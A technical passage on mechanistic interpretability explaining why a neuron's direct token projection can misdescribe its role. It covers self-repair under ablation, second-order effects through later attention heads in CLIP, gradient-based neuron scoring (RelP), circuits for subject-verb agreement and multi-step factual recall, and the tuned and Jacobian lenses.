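If a component has a large direct effect but the model fully compensates for its loss, Rushing and Nanda find it unclear whether the component is unimportant or is important but has backups. The answer depends on what the measurement is for. Anyone planning to delete a neuron needs its total effect, because the rest of the model will respond to the deletion. Explaining how the intact model arrived at a logit requires the direct effects of all the components, including the negative ones that erasing neurons contribute.

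The toy functions for erasure and self-repair each gave a clear answer for a single component. Normalisation is harder to classify. Rushing and Nanda regard it as a mathematical side effect of ablation. But if removing a head shortens the stream, the head was lengthening it in the intact run and so shrinking every logit. A direct effect calculated with a fixed scale leaves out this part of the head's influence on the output.

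The choice matters less for studies that only sort components into important and unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones a researcher selects. Self-repair can still hide a component if it is complete, or push a borderline one below the threshold.

Testing components one at a time can also miss their combined importance. In early results, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still completed the sentences about Mary and John well when they disabled any one MLP after the first layer, but could no longer do the task when they disabled all of these MLPs together. Judged by its individual total effect, each of these MLPs would have seemed dispensable.

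### Does ablation show anything about normal operation?

An ablation can produce a combination of internal activations that no input would cause. Training never covered such states, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda take this objection seriously. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but changed their minds when some of it turned out to come from normalisation. They suspect that further cases will be equally uninteresting.

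The recommended ways to reduce self-repair in ablation experiments are to avoid zero ablation, to freeze the normalisation scale, or to use path patching. Avoiding zero ablation keeps the model closer to its usual states. The other two methods also change what the experiment measures, because they stop parts of the model from responding to the ablation. The more of that response a researcher blocks, the closer the result comes to the direct effect, which the ablation was meant to check.

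Mean ablation can also be a large intervention. Ahmad and colleagues compared the name movers' average outputs with their outputs on pairs of sentences in which the two names trade places. The average usually fell about midway between the two outputs, but for L9H6 it lay outside the range between them in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. The same procedure can therefore be a mild intervention on one head and a strong one on another, although other sentences might produce outputs outside this range.

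Some compensation happens without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers partly reversing each other in ordinary runs, and they showed that models learn this during training. OLMo 7B had no consistent pattern of reversal 5% of the way through training, but by 21% one had begun to appear in the middle layers. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes wrote partly in the direction of the missing output, mostly in early layers. This resembles a backup, but they note that such extreme changes don't occur in normal use.

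However, reversal between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in three sizes of GPT-2, but Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal in the GPT-2 models they tested.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for surviving an ablation, so the ability to compensate probably has another origin. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and many components reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the task is finished. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead.

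The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this account. On more general text, they sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact. They also start copying names when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads and name movers therefore seem to have similar abilities and respond to a similar cue.

Rushing and Nanda also tested whether heads respond to their own output. They added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the same head reads, and the more they added, the further the head's direct effect fell. The head may write less when its output is already present. A simpler explanation could also be that a large added vector increases the normalisation scale at the head's input, which shrinks everything else the head reads. But this can't fully explain the results, since some other heads increased their direct effect in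 the same test.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that the rest of the model doesn't seem to compensate for induction heads or for heads that copy information from the previous token. Some tasks also require several different steps in a fixed order. In the sentences about Mary and John, certain heads first detect that *John* appears twice, and others then steer the name movers away from that name. A later layer can't easily redo such a sequence if one step is missing. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

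Ahmad and colleagues measured gradual responses, which favour the version of the hypothesis in which components correct whatever error remains over the version in which heads activate only after a signal that a task is unfinished.

But many of the components they measured work against the right answer in the intact model, which is odd for components that reduce error. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that suppress names protect the model against confident mistakes, much as entropy neurons do. If so, ablating them should raise the correct name's logit on most sentences but increase the model's average loss on ordinary text.

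## Image-model neurons that act through later attention heads

CLIP is an OpenAI model that places images and text in one vector space. Its neurons are hard to interpret from their direct contributions to the output, which barely help to tell one image from another, even in late layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore interpreted each neuron by its effect through later attention heads.

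### From an image to a vector

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar vectors, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. To classify a photo, a researcher encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and chooses the class whose sentence is most similar to the photo. These similarities play the role of a language model's logits.

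The main experiments use a version called ViT-B-32, whose image encoder is a transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The encoder divides the image into 49 patches and keeps a residual stream for each, plus one for the class token, an extra position that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, the model takes only the class token's stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix P to get the image's vector.

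P therefore takes the place of W_U. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by P gives a direction in the shared space. A researcher can describe that direction by finding texts whose vectors lie close to it, and these texts are the image-model equivalent of a token list.

### Why the direct projection fails

The image's vector is computed from the class token alone, so a neuron that fires at a patch has no direct effect on that vector. For example, a neuron that responds to snow in one corner of a photo can affect the vector only after a later attention head carries the neuron's output to the class token.

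Neurons that fire at the class token do have a direct path, but what the MLPs add there is nearly the same for every image. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs at once with their averages over ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in three CLIP models that started between 70% and 78%. Averaging the direct contributions of the attention layers also made little difference, except in the last four. None of the three models was ViT-B-32, though one has the same number of layers.

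The MLPs' direct contributions could still be large despite this test, because replacing a vector with its average changes nothing if the MLP adds the same vector to every image. Such a vector favours some classes over others whatever the photo shows, much as L0H2 in GELU-4L favoured *bottom* over *top* on unrelated text. The test also measures only the combined effect of all MLPs, so individual neurons' contributions could vary between images and still cancel out. But if direct contributions hardly help CLIP distinguish images, a label based on them is unlikely to describe what a neuron does.

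### Why ablating one neuron reveals little

Ablation is an alternative that covers every route from a neuron to the output, but it can understate a neuron's importance in CLIP, where many neurons carry the same information. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score of the correct class, which leads the next class by 3. Removing any one of them reduces the lead to 1 but leaves the classification unchanged, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Removing all three puts the correct class 3 behind.

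This can happen without any change elsewhere in the model, since the other two neurons write what they wrote before. Self-repair can further hide a neuron's role. Gandelsman and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating each neuron's own contribution to the output while holding the rest of the run fixed.

### Deriving the second-order effect

Take one neuron with output vector w and one attention head in a later layer. At position i the neuron's activation is pᵢ, so it adds pᵢ w to the residual stream there.

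The head brings information from all positions to the class token. It multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed value-output matrix, W_VO, and adds up the results, weighting each by the attention aᵢ that the class token pays to that position. The attention weights add up to 1. If they stay at their values from the intact run, the head's output is linear in what it reads, and the neuron's part of it is

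Σᵢ aᵢ W_VO (pᵢ w)

The head adds this to the class token's stream, and P maps it to the shared space. Since aᵢ and pᵢ are plain numbers, they can move to the front:

effect through one head = (Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ) × (P W_VO w)

Summing this expression over all heads in later layers gives the neuron's second-order effect. The first factor depends on the image and measures how strongly the neuron fires at the positions the head attends to. The second factor depends only on the model's weights and gives the direction in which the neuron, acting through that head, shifts the image's vector.

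The direct projection is P w, without W_VO, and this one missing matrix can change the reading completely. Suppose that an image has only two patches and the neuron and head behave as follows:

| Position | Activation | Attention from the class token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| First patch | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Second patch | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 3. Suppose the shared space has two coordinates, the first for *snow* and the second for *sled*, and P leaves vectors unchanged. The neuron's output vector is (1, 0), and W_VO turns it into (0, 2). The direct projection is therefore (1, 0), which suggests that the neuron promotes *snow*. But the neuron is inactive at the class token, so its direct effect on this image is zero. Its second-order effect is 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6), which promotes *sled*.

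The real model also normalises the stream before P and before each attention layer. Gandelsman and colleagues write each normalisation as a scaling plus a shift, and divide the shift equally among the neurons that could contribute to it. Most of these extra terms are constants, so they drop out of the difference between an effect and its average.

### Late layers and few images

The researchers took one layer of ViT-B-32 at a time, replaced the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet photos, and measured accuracy on other photos. The largest drops came from layers 8 to 10. These layers feed attention layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects. Neurons in layer 11 have no second-order effect by definition, because no attention layer follows them. In the larger ViT-L-14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more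 layers.

Each neuron matters for fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers kept a neuron's second-order effect on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on all others, accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced the effect with its average only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy fell significantly.

They applied the change to all neurons in a layer together, using a separate set of images for each neuron. The small effects therefore make little difference to accuracy even when thousands are combined. The result is less informative about any one neuron, because a few exceptions would barely change the total effect. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. In their earlier study, Gandelsman and colleagues found attention heads that specialise in colours, textures and the number of objects, and a neuron could change how CLIP represents these without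 changing which class ranks first.

### Second-order effects against ablation in layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues then compared their measure with ordinary mean ablation, using a separate mean for each position. They call the resulting change the indirect effect, but it is a total effect because it also includes the direct path.

OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, gives 63.2% as the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B-32 without any ablation. The exact baseline for this experiment may differ somewhat, because accuracy depends on the wording of the class descriptions and on the choice of test photos. For layer 9, the results were:

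| | Accuracy after mean ablation | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Total effects | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing the variation in the second-order effects lowers performance by about 34 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the ordinary ablation. The researchers attribute the difference to self-repair. Both procedures ablate all of layer 9, so the difference must come from what happens after that layer, including changes in the normalisation scale, rather than from redundancy among the layer's neurons.

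The larger drop shows that the route through later heads carries information CLIP needs to classify images. It doesn't show that this route is the neurons' whole function, or even that 34 points is a better estimate of their importance than 11. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the correct class's score through one head, while a later MLP responds to the same neuron and subtracts 4 through another head. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions and lowers the score by 1. Removing only the second-order effect leaves the −4 without the +5 that normally accompanies it, so the score falls by 5. The MLP's subtraction would be erasure rather than self-repair, and the accuracy figures are consistent with either.

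The second column of the table concerns the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation in a neuron's effect across images. An effect that varies along one direction is much easier to label, so 48.2% is a clear practical advantage over 11.0%.

However, some of this advantage follows from the definition. For a given neuron, each later head has one fixed direction, P W_VO w. Two attention layers with 12 heads each come after layer 9, so the second-order effect can combine at most 24 directions, ignoring normalisation. If one head dominates, the effect lies almost entirely along that head's direction. The total effect can vary across all 512 dimensions of the shared space.

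One direction still leaves about half of the variance unexplained. But accuracy hardly fell when the researchers replaced every neuron's second-order effect in a layer with its average plus a shift along its main direction, so the unexplained variance makes little difference to classification.

### Describing neurons in words

Gandelsman and colleagues labeled a neuron by approximating its main direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. They chose the texts from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 4, the top texts included *snowy*, *frost* and "Picture with falling snowflakes". For neuron 2914, they included *yacht*, *cabriolet* and a description of a stretch limousine. The photos on which neuron 2914 had its largest effects included both boats and cars.

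With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations nearly preserved the original accuracy. This is weak evidence for any particular label, because 128 texts picked from tens of thousands and summed with freely chosen weights can approximate many directions in a 512-dimensional space, including directions with no simple meaning.

A better test used the labels to predict CLIP's mistakes. If the same neurons push images towards both *deer* and an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP classify the dog as a deer. The researchers took the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 whose directions best separated two classes and collected the words most strongly linked to the wrong class. A language model turned these words into picture descriptions, and an image generator produced 100 pictures. They removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one, and ran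 the experiment three times.

They repeated the procedure with directions from the total effects, with 100 random neurons, and with words whose text vectors were simply closest to the difference between the classes. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP:

| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Total effects | Closest words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
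| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Second-order effects gave the best results on all five tasks, but some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the horse task, for example, the standard deviation was 1.9 for second-order effects and 3.7 for total effects. The advantage is much clearer for dogs and deer.

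This is stronger evidence than the ablations because CLIP processed each new picture normally, so the labels predicted something about the complete model, including the parts that the calculation ignores. They did so only for groups of 100 neurons, though, and most pictures did not fool the model. A researcher could check a single label by raising that neuron's activation, letting the later layers respond, and measuring whether the image's vector moves in the predicted direction.

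### Routes that the calculation leaves out

The second-order effect holds attention weights fixed, but in the real model a neuron can change them by altering a later head's queries or keys. If a neuron's only function were to make later heads attend to faces, its second-order effect would not capture this. Gandelsman and colleagues leave such neurons to future work.

The calculation also follows each neuron's output through exactly one head, so it omits routes through a later MLP or more than one head. Few such routes remain for a neuron in layer 10, but a neuron in layer 3 has many and may therefore be important even if its second-order effect is small.

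The second-order effect also leaves out interactions between neurons. The researchers give the example of a neuron that pushes towards *dog* but might stay inactive when another neuron pushes towards *frog*. The second-order effect describes what a neuron contributes when it fires, but not what made it fire or which other neurons it switches on or off.

The method also takes more computation than a direct projection. The direction for each head comes from the weights alone, but finding a neuron's main direction requires its activations and the attention weights on thousands of images. The layer-by-layer ablations of ViT-L-14 took five days on one GPU.

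Most vision models don't have a shared space for images and text. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the second-order method as specific to CLIP and propose training a linear map from a vision model's activations into CLIP's space. They train the map on 100,000 photos and the labels the model predicts for them, so it captures which concepts accompany an activation but doesn't trace the path from a neuron to the output. They score the map's descriptions on the final classification layer, where each neuron represents one class by design. These neurons are the easiest to read directly, so a high score on them is little evidence that the descriptions are accurate for neurons that act through later attention heads.

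### Applying the method to language models

The algebra also applies to a language model, with the position whose next token the model is predicting in place of the class token and W_U in place of P. In "The capital of France is", a neuron that fires at *France* has an additional token list for each later head that attends from *is* to *France*. Passing the neuron's output vector through the head's value-output matrix and then W_U gives this list. *Paris* could top one of these lists without appearing on the list obtained by applying W_U directly. Lieberum and colleagues used the same idea in Chinchilla 70B when they projected MLP outputs through a correct letter head, and researchers have similarly read neurons in small text models through a following head.

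A neuron then has many lists instead of one. In GPT-2 small, 72 heads come after a neuron in layer 5, and only the attention weights on a particular text show which of the 72 lists matter there. Each entry in a list is also a single token, whereas a direction in CLIP's space can match a whole phrase such as "Picture with falling snowflakes". One direction per neuron was enough to preserve accuracy in CLIP, but that doesn't show that a language-model neuron's lists would agree with each other.

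CLIP's nearly constant direct effects don't carry over to language models either. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a neuron has a direct path to some prediction wherever it fires, and late MLPs such as MLP 10 in GPT-2 small use this path heavily. For late neurons in a language model, the second-order effect can supplement the token list but not replace it.

Omitting later MLPs is also more serious in language models. MLP 8 in GPT-2 small and most of the neurons that Oh and colleagues classified act mostly through later MLPs. A calculation that follows only paths through attention heads would miss these effects. If it also held attention weights fixed, it would miss any neuron that works like head L24 H18 in Chinchilla 70B, whose output affects where later heads attend.

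## Neurons that carry an intermediate step of a computation

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a language model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A neuron that supplies *Texas* helps the model produce *Austin*. If *Texas* is at the top of the neuron's token list, the list correctly describes what the neuron writes but doesn't show that it supports *Austin*. The neuron's direct effect favours *Texas*, which is a wrong answer.

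Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for neurons that carry an intermediate step in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and about 460,000 feed-forward neurons. They scored each neuron with an estimate that includes its effects through later layers, instead of unembedding its output vector.

### Scoring neurons with a gradient

The researchers used a method called RelP, short for relevance patching, which scores all neurons at once and is therefore much faster than ablating them one by one. The model first processes a prompt normally. RelP then treats each nonlinear step as a linear one that gives the same result on that prompt. The normalisation scale and the attention weights keep their values from the run. The activation function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, keeps that number. RelP then computes the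 gradient, which is how much the output score rises in this simplified model per unit of the neuron's activation:

neuron's score = activation × gradient

Gated layers need a correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. Suppose both quantities equal u, and u = 3, so the output is u² = 9. The gradient of u² is 2u = 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 3 × 6 = 18, twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that a path's credit doesn't double every time it crosses a gated layer.

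The gradient covers paths through later heads and MLPs, but it misses some effects because RelP holds certain values fixed. One of these is the normalisation scale, so RelP doesn't count an entropy neuron's effect on it. RelP also underestimates neurons that keep other neurons switched off. Suppose a later neuron with the activation function SiLU would receive an input of 2, but an earlier neuron subtracts 5. The input is then −3, which SiLU multiplies by only 0.05. RelP holds that multiplier fixed and estimates that the earlier neuron lowers the later one's activation by about 0.24, but removing the earlier neuron would raise that activation by 1.9.

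For this reason, Arora and colleagues used the scores only to choose neurons and then tested their choices on the unmodified model.

### A few hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

They first tested the method on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with *have*, not *has*. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages, and measured how much of the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the highest-scoring neurons' activations with their averages to see whether the lead disappeared.

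The paper's abstract states that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on this task; near-perfect results on both tests, however, required about 200. These counts treat a neuron at two positions as two neurons, and they come from four simple sentence types with 40 test pairs each.

In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at *secretaries* are mostly in the middle layers, and many respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. The important neurons at *cars*, where the model predicts the verb, are mostly in the last few layers. One layer-17 neuron at *secretaries* fires on plural nouns in several languages. It has no direct path to the verb prediction, so its token list can't show how it helps the model choose *have*.

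### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

RelP selected 257 neurons for the question about Dallas. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 that seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The descriptions summarise the texts that activate a neuron, so they don't show whether the token lists of the "Texas" neurons contain *Texas*.

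The scores alone can't establish that these neurons carry an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues calculated them for the sum of the five highest logits, not for *Austin* alone. If *Texas* was among those five tokens, a neuron could have scored highly just by promoting *Texas* directly.

The steering experiment is better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of one group of neurons by a factor between −4 and 4 and ran the rest of the model on the result. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still answered with a state capital, but that of a different state. If these neurons only promoted the word *Texas*, suppressing them should have made the model more likely to answer *Austin*. Later components must therefore use these neurons' output to determine the capital.

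Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The model may not need this group to answer, since *capital* and *Dallas* already point to Austin. Some of the 234 neurons left out of the groups could also carry the same information. The successful results are limited because they come from one prompt, with one factor chosen for each group, and a factor of 4 or −4 can push activations far outside their normal range.

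The researchers tested a single layer 23 neuron on all 50 questions in the dataset. The neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group and, according to its description, responds to *is* in statements about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the model's top answer for most questions from the capital to the state, such as from *Austin* to *Texas*. The intermediate answer therefore competes strongly with the final one, as expected if the neurons that supply *Texas* also promote that word directly.

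Other neurons supply only part of an answer. When the model added two numbers below 100, one neuron in layer 28 had a high score almost exclusively when the sum ended in 7. Separate neurons handled the tens digit, with a less clean pattern. If the token list of the neuron for sums ending in 7 contained *17*, *27* and *37*, it would describe the neuron's contribution well without identifying the sum. The neuron's automatic description is less useful because it mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents.

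### Reading an output through the next head

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) choose how to read an MLP's output based on which later component uses it. They trained transformers with up to four layers on tasks such as copying or sorting a list, and translated each model into a program.

The full program represents every path through the model separately, so it grows very quickly as layers are added. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model gave 56 lines of code and a four-layer model gave 16.2 million. The researchers then removed connections between components and replaced what each removed connection had carried with a constant vector, trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Both programs shrank to three lines. The researchers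 accepted a shortened program if its predictions matched the model's on at least 90% of inputs.

This procedure removes connections rather than whole components, so it can cut an MLP's direct path to the output but keep its path through a later head. In one of the graphs that Huang and colleagues use to explain their method, the MLP in layer 0 feeds a head in layer 1, and the final unembedding receives only that head's output.

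The MLP's output therefore has to pass through V, the matrix the head applies to what it copies, before it reaches W_U, as with the second-order effect in CLIP. A token list leaves out V and describes only the direct path. In this graph, a constant has already replaced that path, so the list describes a side effect that the model's predictions don't depend on.

The ordinary projection is still correct when an MLP feeds the unembedding directly. In a model trained to sort numbers, an attention head collects the numbers larger than the current one, giving the most weight to the smallest of them. An MLP then selects the number with the most weight. Its output goes straight to the logits, so unembedding it gives the correct next number in the sorted list.

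### Outputs that change where a head attends

In the layer-0 example, the head also uses the MLP's output to compute its queries and keys, which determine where it attends. Multiplying by V and W_U can't describe this effect. A program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a copying model shows why. The model receives a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9 and must reproduce it. After writing 14, it should write 23.

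The first attention head stores at each position the token that came just before:

| Token at this position | Stored by the first head |
|---|---|
| 23 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 |
| 9 | 6 |

The second head, an induction head, attends to the position where the stored token matches the current one. The current token is 14, so this is the first row, and the head copies 23 from it. Unembedding what the first head stored in that row would give *14*, although the model uses it to produce *23*.

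Adding the second head's matrix V to the projection would not correct this reading, because the second head copies the token at the position, not the stored one. If the list had been 14, 6, 23, 9, the same stored 14 would have helped the model produce 6. The token that the stored token promotes depends on what else is at that position, so no fixed token list can describe its effect.

This example involves an attention head, but the same problem applies to a neuron that influences a later head's queries or keys. Suppose a head attends equally to *Paris* and *Rome*, and a neuron that fires at *Paris* raises the attention score there by 2. The head's attention to *Paris* rises from 50% to 88%, so it copies *Paris* more strongly. If the neuron fired at *Rome* instead, it would promote *Rome*. Huang and colleagues therefore examine such outputs by listing the query-key pairs that produce high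 attention.

Like the second-order effect, RelP gives a neuron no credit for this, because it keeps the attention weights fixed.

The translation into programs works only for some models. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a trained model could handle inputs longer than those in training, and for nine of the 14 formal-language models with this ability. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that an entire language model could be expressed as a simple program. They treat each MLP as a single operation, so their results don't show how often individual neurons act through a later head.

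### From a plural noun to a plural verb in Pythia-1B

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced individual neurons through a later head in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. They studied sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be *are*. They selected 18 neurons and one attention head, partly with RelP and partly by hand:

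- Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 fire strongly at the subject when it is plural, and hardly at all when it is singular.
- Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) carries this information to the end of the phrase.
- Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 raise or lower the logits of singular and plural verbs.

Replacing the activations of all these components with their averages reduced the correct verb's average lead from 3.48 to 0.76 logits. Using activations from the same sentence with the opposite subject (*key* instead of *keys*) changed the lead to −2.29, so the model preferred the wrong verb. Changing the subject in the text itself gave a lead of −3.48.

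Token lists should work well for the late neurons. One neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects, and its output vector promotes *are*, *were* and *have* while suppressing *is*, *was* and *has*. However, five of the eight late neurons work against the correct verb, and ablating them increased the correct verb's lead by about a quarter.

The ten early neurons can affect the verb only through an attention head. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction within L13 H7 accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. For this task, it would therefore be more useful to describe an early neuron by how far its output vector, after passing through the head, points along that direction.

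The route can change even when the neurons stay important. At step 8,000 of training, the main head for agreement was L15 H7, and by step 18,000 it was L13 H7. All 21 subject-position neurons in the smaller, later set had been in the set of 42 at step 8,000. Training also changed the neurons' weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the head.

Even in the finished model, the route depends on the sentence. Swapping the components' activations between singular and plural sentences usually moved the verb prediction at least 80% of the way to the opposite form. When the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the swap moved the prediction 42% of the way. They suggest that the late neurons may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun.

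### Including or excluding later MLPs

In their main analysis, Yao and colleagues exclude paths through later MLPs when they score neurons with RelP, so a neuron's score counts only effects that travel along the residual stream and through attention heads. They call these scores "direct", but the direct effect that a token list describes is narrower because it also excludes paths through attention heads.

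They then repeated the scoring with later MLPs included. The new ranking shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with the original, but only 356 of its top 1,024. This is still far more than chance, since two random selections of 1,024 from the model's 131,072 neurons would share about eight. They also measured each neuron's contribution relative to its activation on the opposite sentence instead of zero. That kept 944 of the top 1,024 neurons, so the choice of paths affected the ranking much more than the choice of baseline.

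A chain of two neurons shows the problem with each option. Suppose an early neuron has no direct effect on the correct token's logit but activates a later neuron in another MLP, which adds 3 to that logit. Without the early neuron, the later one stays inactive.

| | Score with later MLPs included | Score with later MLPs excluded | Loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neuron | 3 | 0 | 3 |
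| Later neuron | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both together | 6 (sum of scores) | 3 (sum of scores) | 3 |

Including later MLPs gives each neuron the right score on its own but counts the same 3 logits twice. The scores add up correctly if later MLPs are excluded, but then the early neuron gets no credit even though the result depends on it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see no clearly unbiased choice.

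Excluding later MLPs can also overstate a neuron's contribution, because the score, like a token list, then doesn't count whatever those MLPs erase from the neuron's output.

The two rankings performed almost equally well in intervention tests. Averaging the activations of the top 1,024 neurons together with the main attention heads removed 97.6% of the correct verb's lead with the ranking that excludes later MLPs, and 94.9% with the other. The top 16 neurons accounted for 51.7% and 54.9%, respectively, of what the 1,024 neurons added to the heads' effect. Most of the neurons on which the rankings disagree may therefore matter little for subject-verb agreement, or different sets of neurons may carry much of the same information. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

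Arora and colleagues faced the same choice when they measured connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. If neuron A affects neuron C only by activating neuron B, including intermediate MLPs gives a connection from A to C that repeats the path through B. Excluding them gives only the connections from A to B and from B to C. Excluding them worked better in their tests. Circuits with about 100,000 of these connections preserved more than 80% of the model's performance on agreement.

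This result supports excluding intermediate MLPs when drawing a circuit, because the circuit's other connections show the indirect paths. A token list doesn't include those connections, so a reader who sees only the list misses the neuron's indirect paths.

### How much of each neuron's effect is direct

The overlap between the rankings doesn't show what fraction of a neuron's effect is direct. Two neurons could keep the same rank even if one lost a tenth of its score and the other lost half. In Pythia-1B, though, the architecture alone determines this fraction for 14 of the 18 neurons in the circuit, if one keeps the normalisation scale fixed:

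| Neurons | Number | Direct share of the effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| At the subject, layers 1 to 12 | 10 | 0% |
| At the end of the phrase, layer 14 | 4 | Not determined by position |
| At the end of the phrase, layer 15 | 4 | 100% |

The subject neurons have no direct path to the verb's logits. The neurons in layer 15 can affect the logits only directly, because no component comes after them. The neurons in layer 14 can act both directly and through layer 15, so only a measurement would show how much of their effect is direct.

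These figures apply to sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". After just "The keys", the model predicts the verb at the subject's position, where the same ten neurons fire. They then have a direct path to the verb's logits, so their direct share can be nonzero. A neuron's direct share therefore depends on the sentence as well as on the neuron's layer and weights.

RelP could estimate the direct and total effects of every neuron in a model using two backward passes. One pass with all later heads and MLPs blocked would give the direct score, and another with none blocked would give an approximate total. The total would still omit changes in attention and normalisation, so researchers would need to check it by ablating a sample of neurons from each layer. Reporting both scores with their signs, rather than a ratio, would show whether later layers reinforce, cancel or reverse the direct effect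 shown in the token list.

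## Readouts that include the later layers

RelP estimates a neuron's effect through later layers, but only for one prompt at a time. A token list applies to any prompt because it skips the later layers. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens compromise between the two by replacing the later layers with a fixed linear map, with a separate map for each layer of the model. Researchers developed both lenses to read the residual stream, but the maps can also be applied to a neuron's output vector.

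### The tuned lens

Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, they had found that the logit lens was unreliable in early layers, favoured certain tokens, and failed completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. They therefore trained a correction for each layer. If h is the stream after that layer,

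tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

This training teaches the tuned lens to use any information that helps predict the model's final output, whether or not the model uses that information. Suppose a neuron fires only when the next word will be *red*, but no later component reads its output and W_U maps that output to zero. Ablating the neuron doesn't change the model's prediction. But the tuned lens will still learn to map the neuron's output vector to *red* if nothing else in the stream predicts *red* as well as the neuron does.

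Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question where the model has to think of *Mars* before it can answer *red*, the tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38% of the way through the model. *Mars* appeared only at lower ranks, if at all.

The result for the first third of the model is even more discouraging for reading neurons. There, A barely changed the stream, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of b, which is the same for every input and so can't distinguish one neuron from another. Multiplying an early neuron's output vector by A and then W_U would give roughly the same token list as multiplying it by W_U alone, even though early neurons have the most later layers to act through.

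### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues calculate their map from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final stream per unit of change in one coordinate of an earlier stream, for very small changes. The Jacobian lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

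Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at position t after layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer, and the readout is

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a direction's general effect and effects specific to that text. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general effect.

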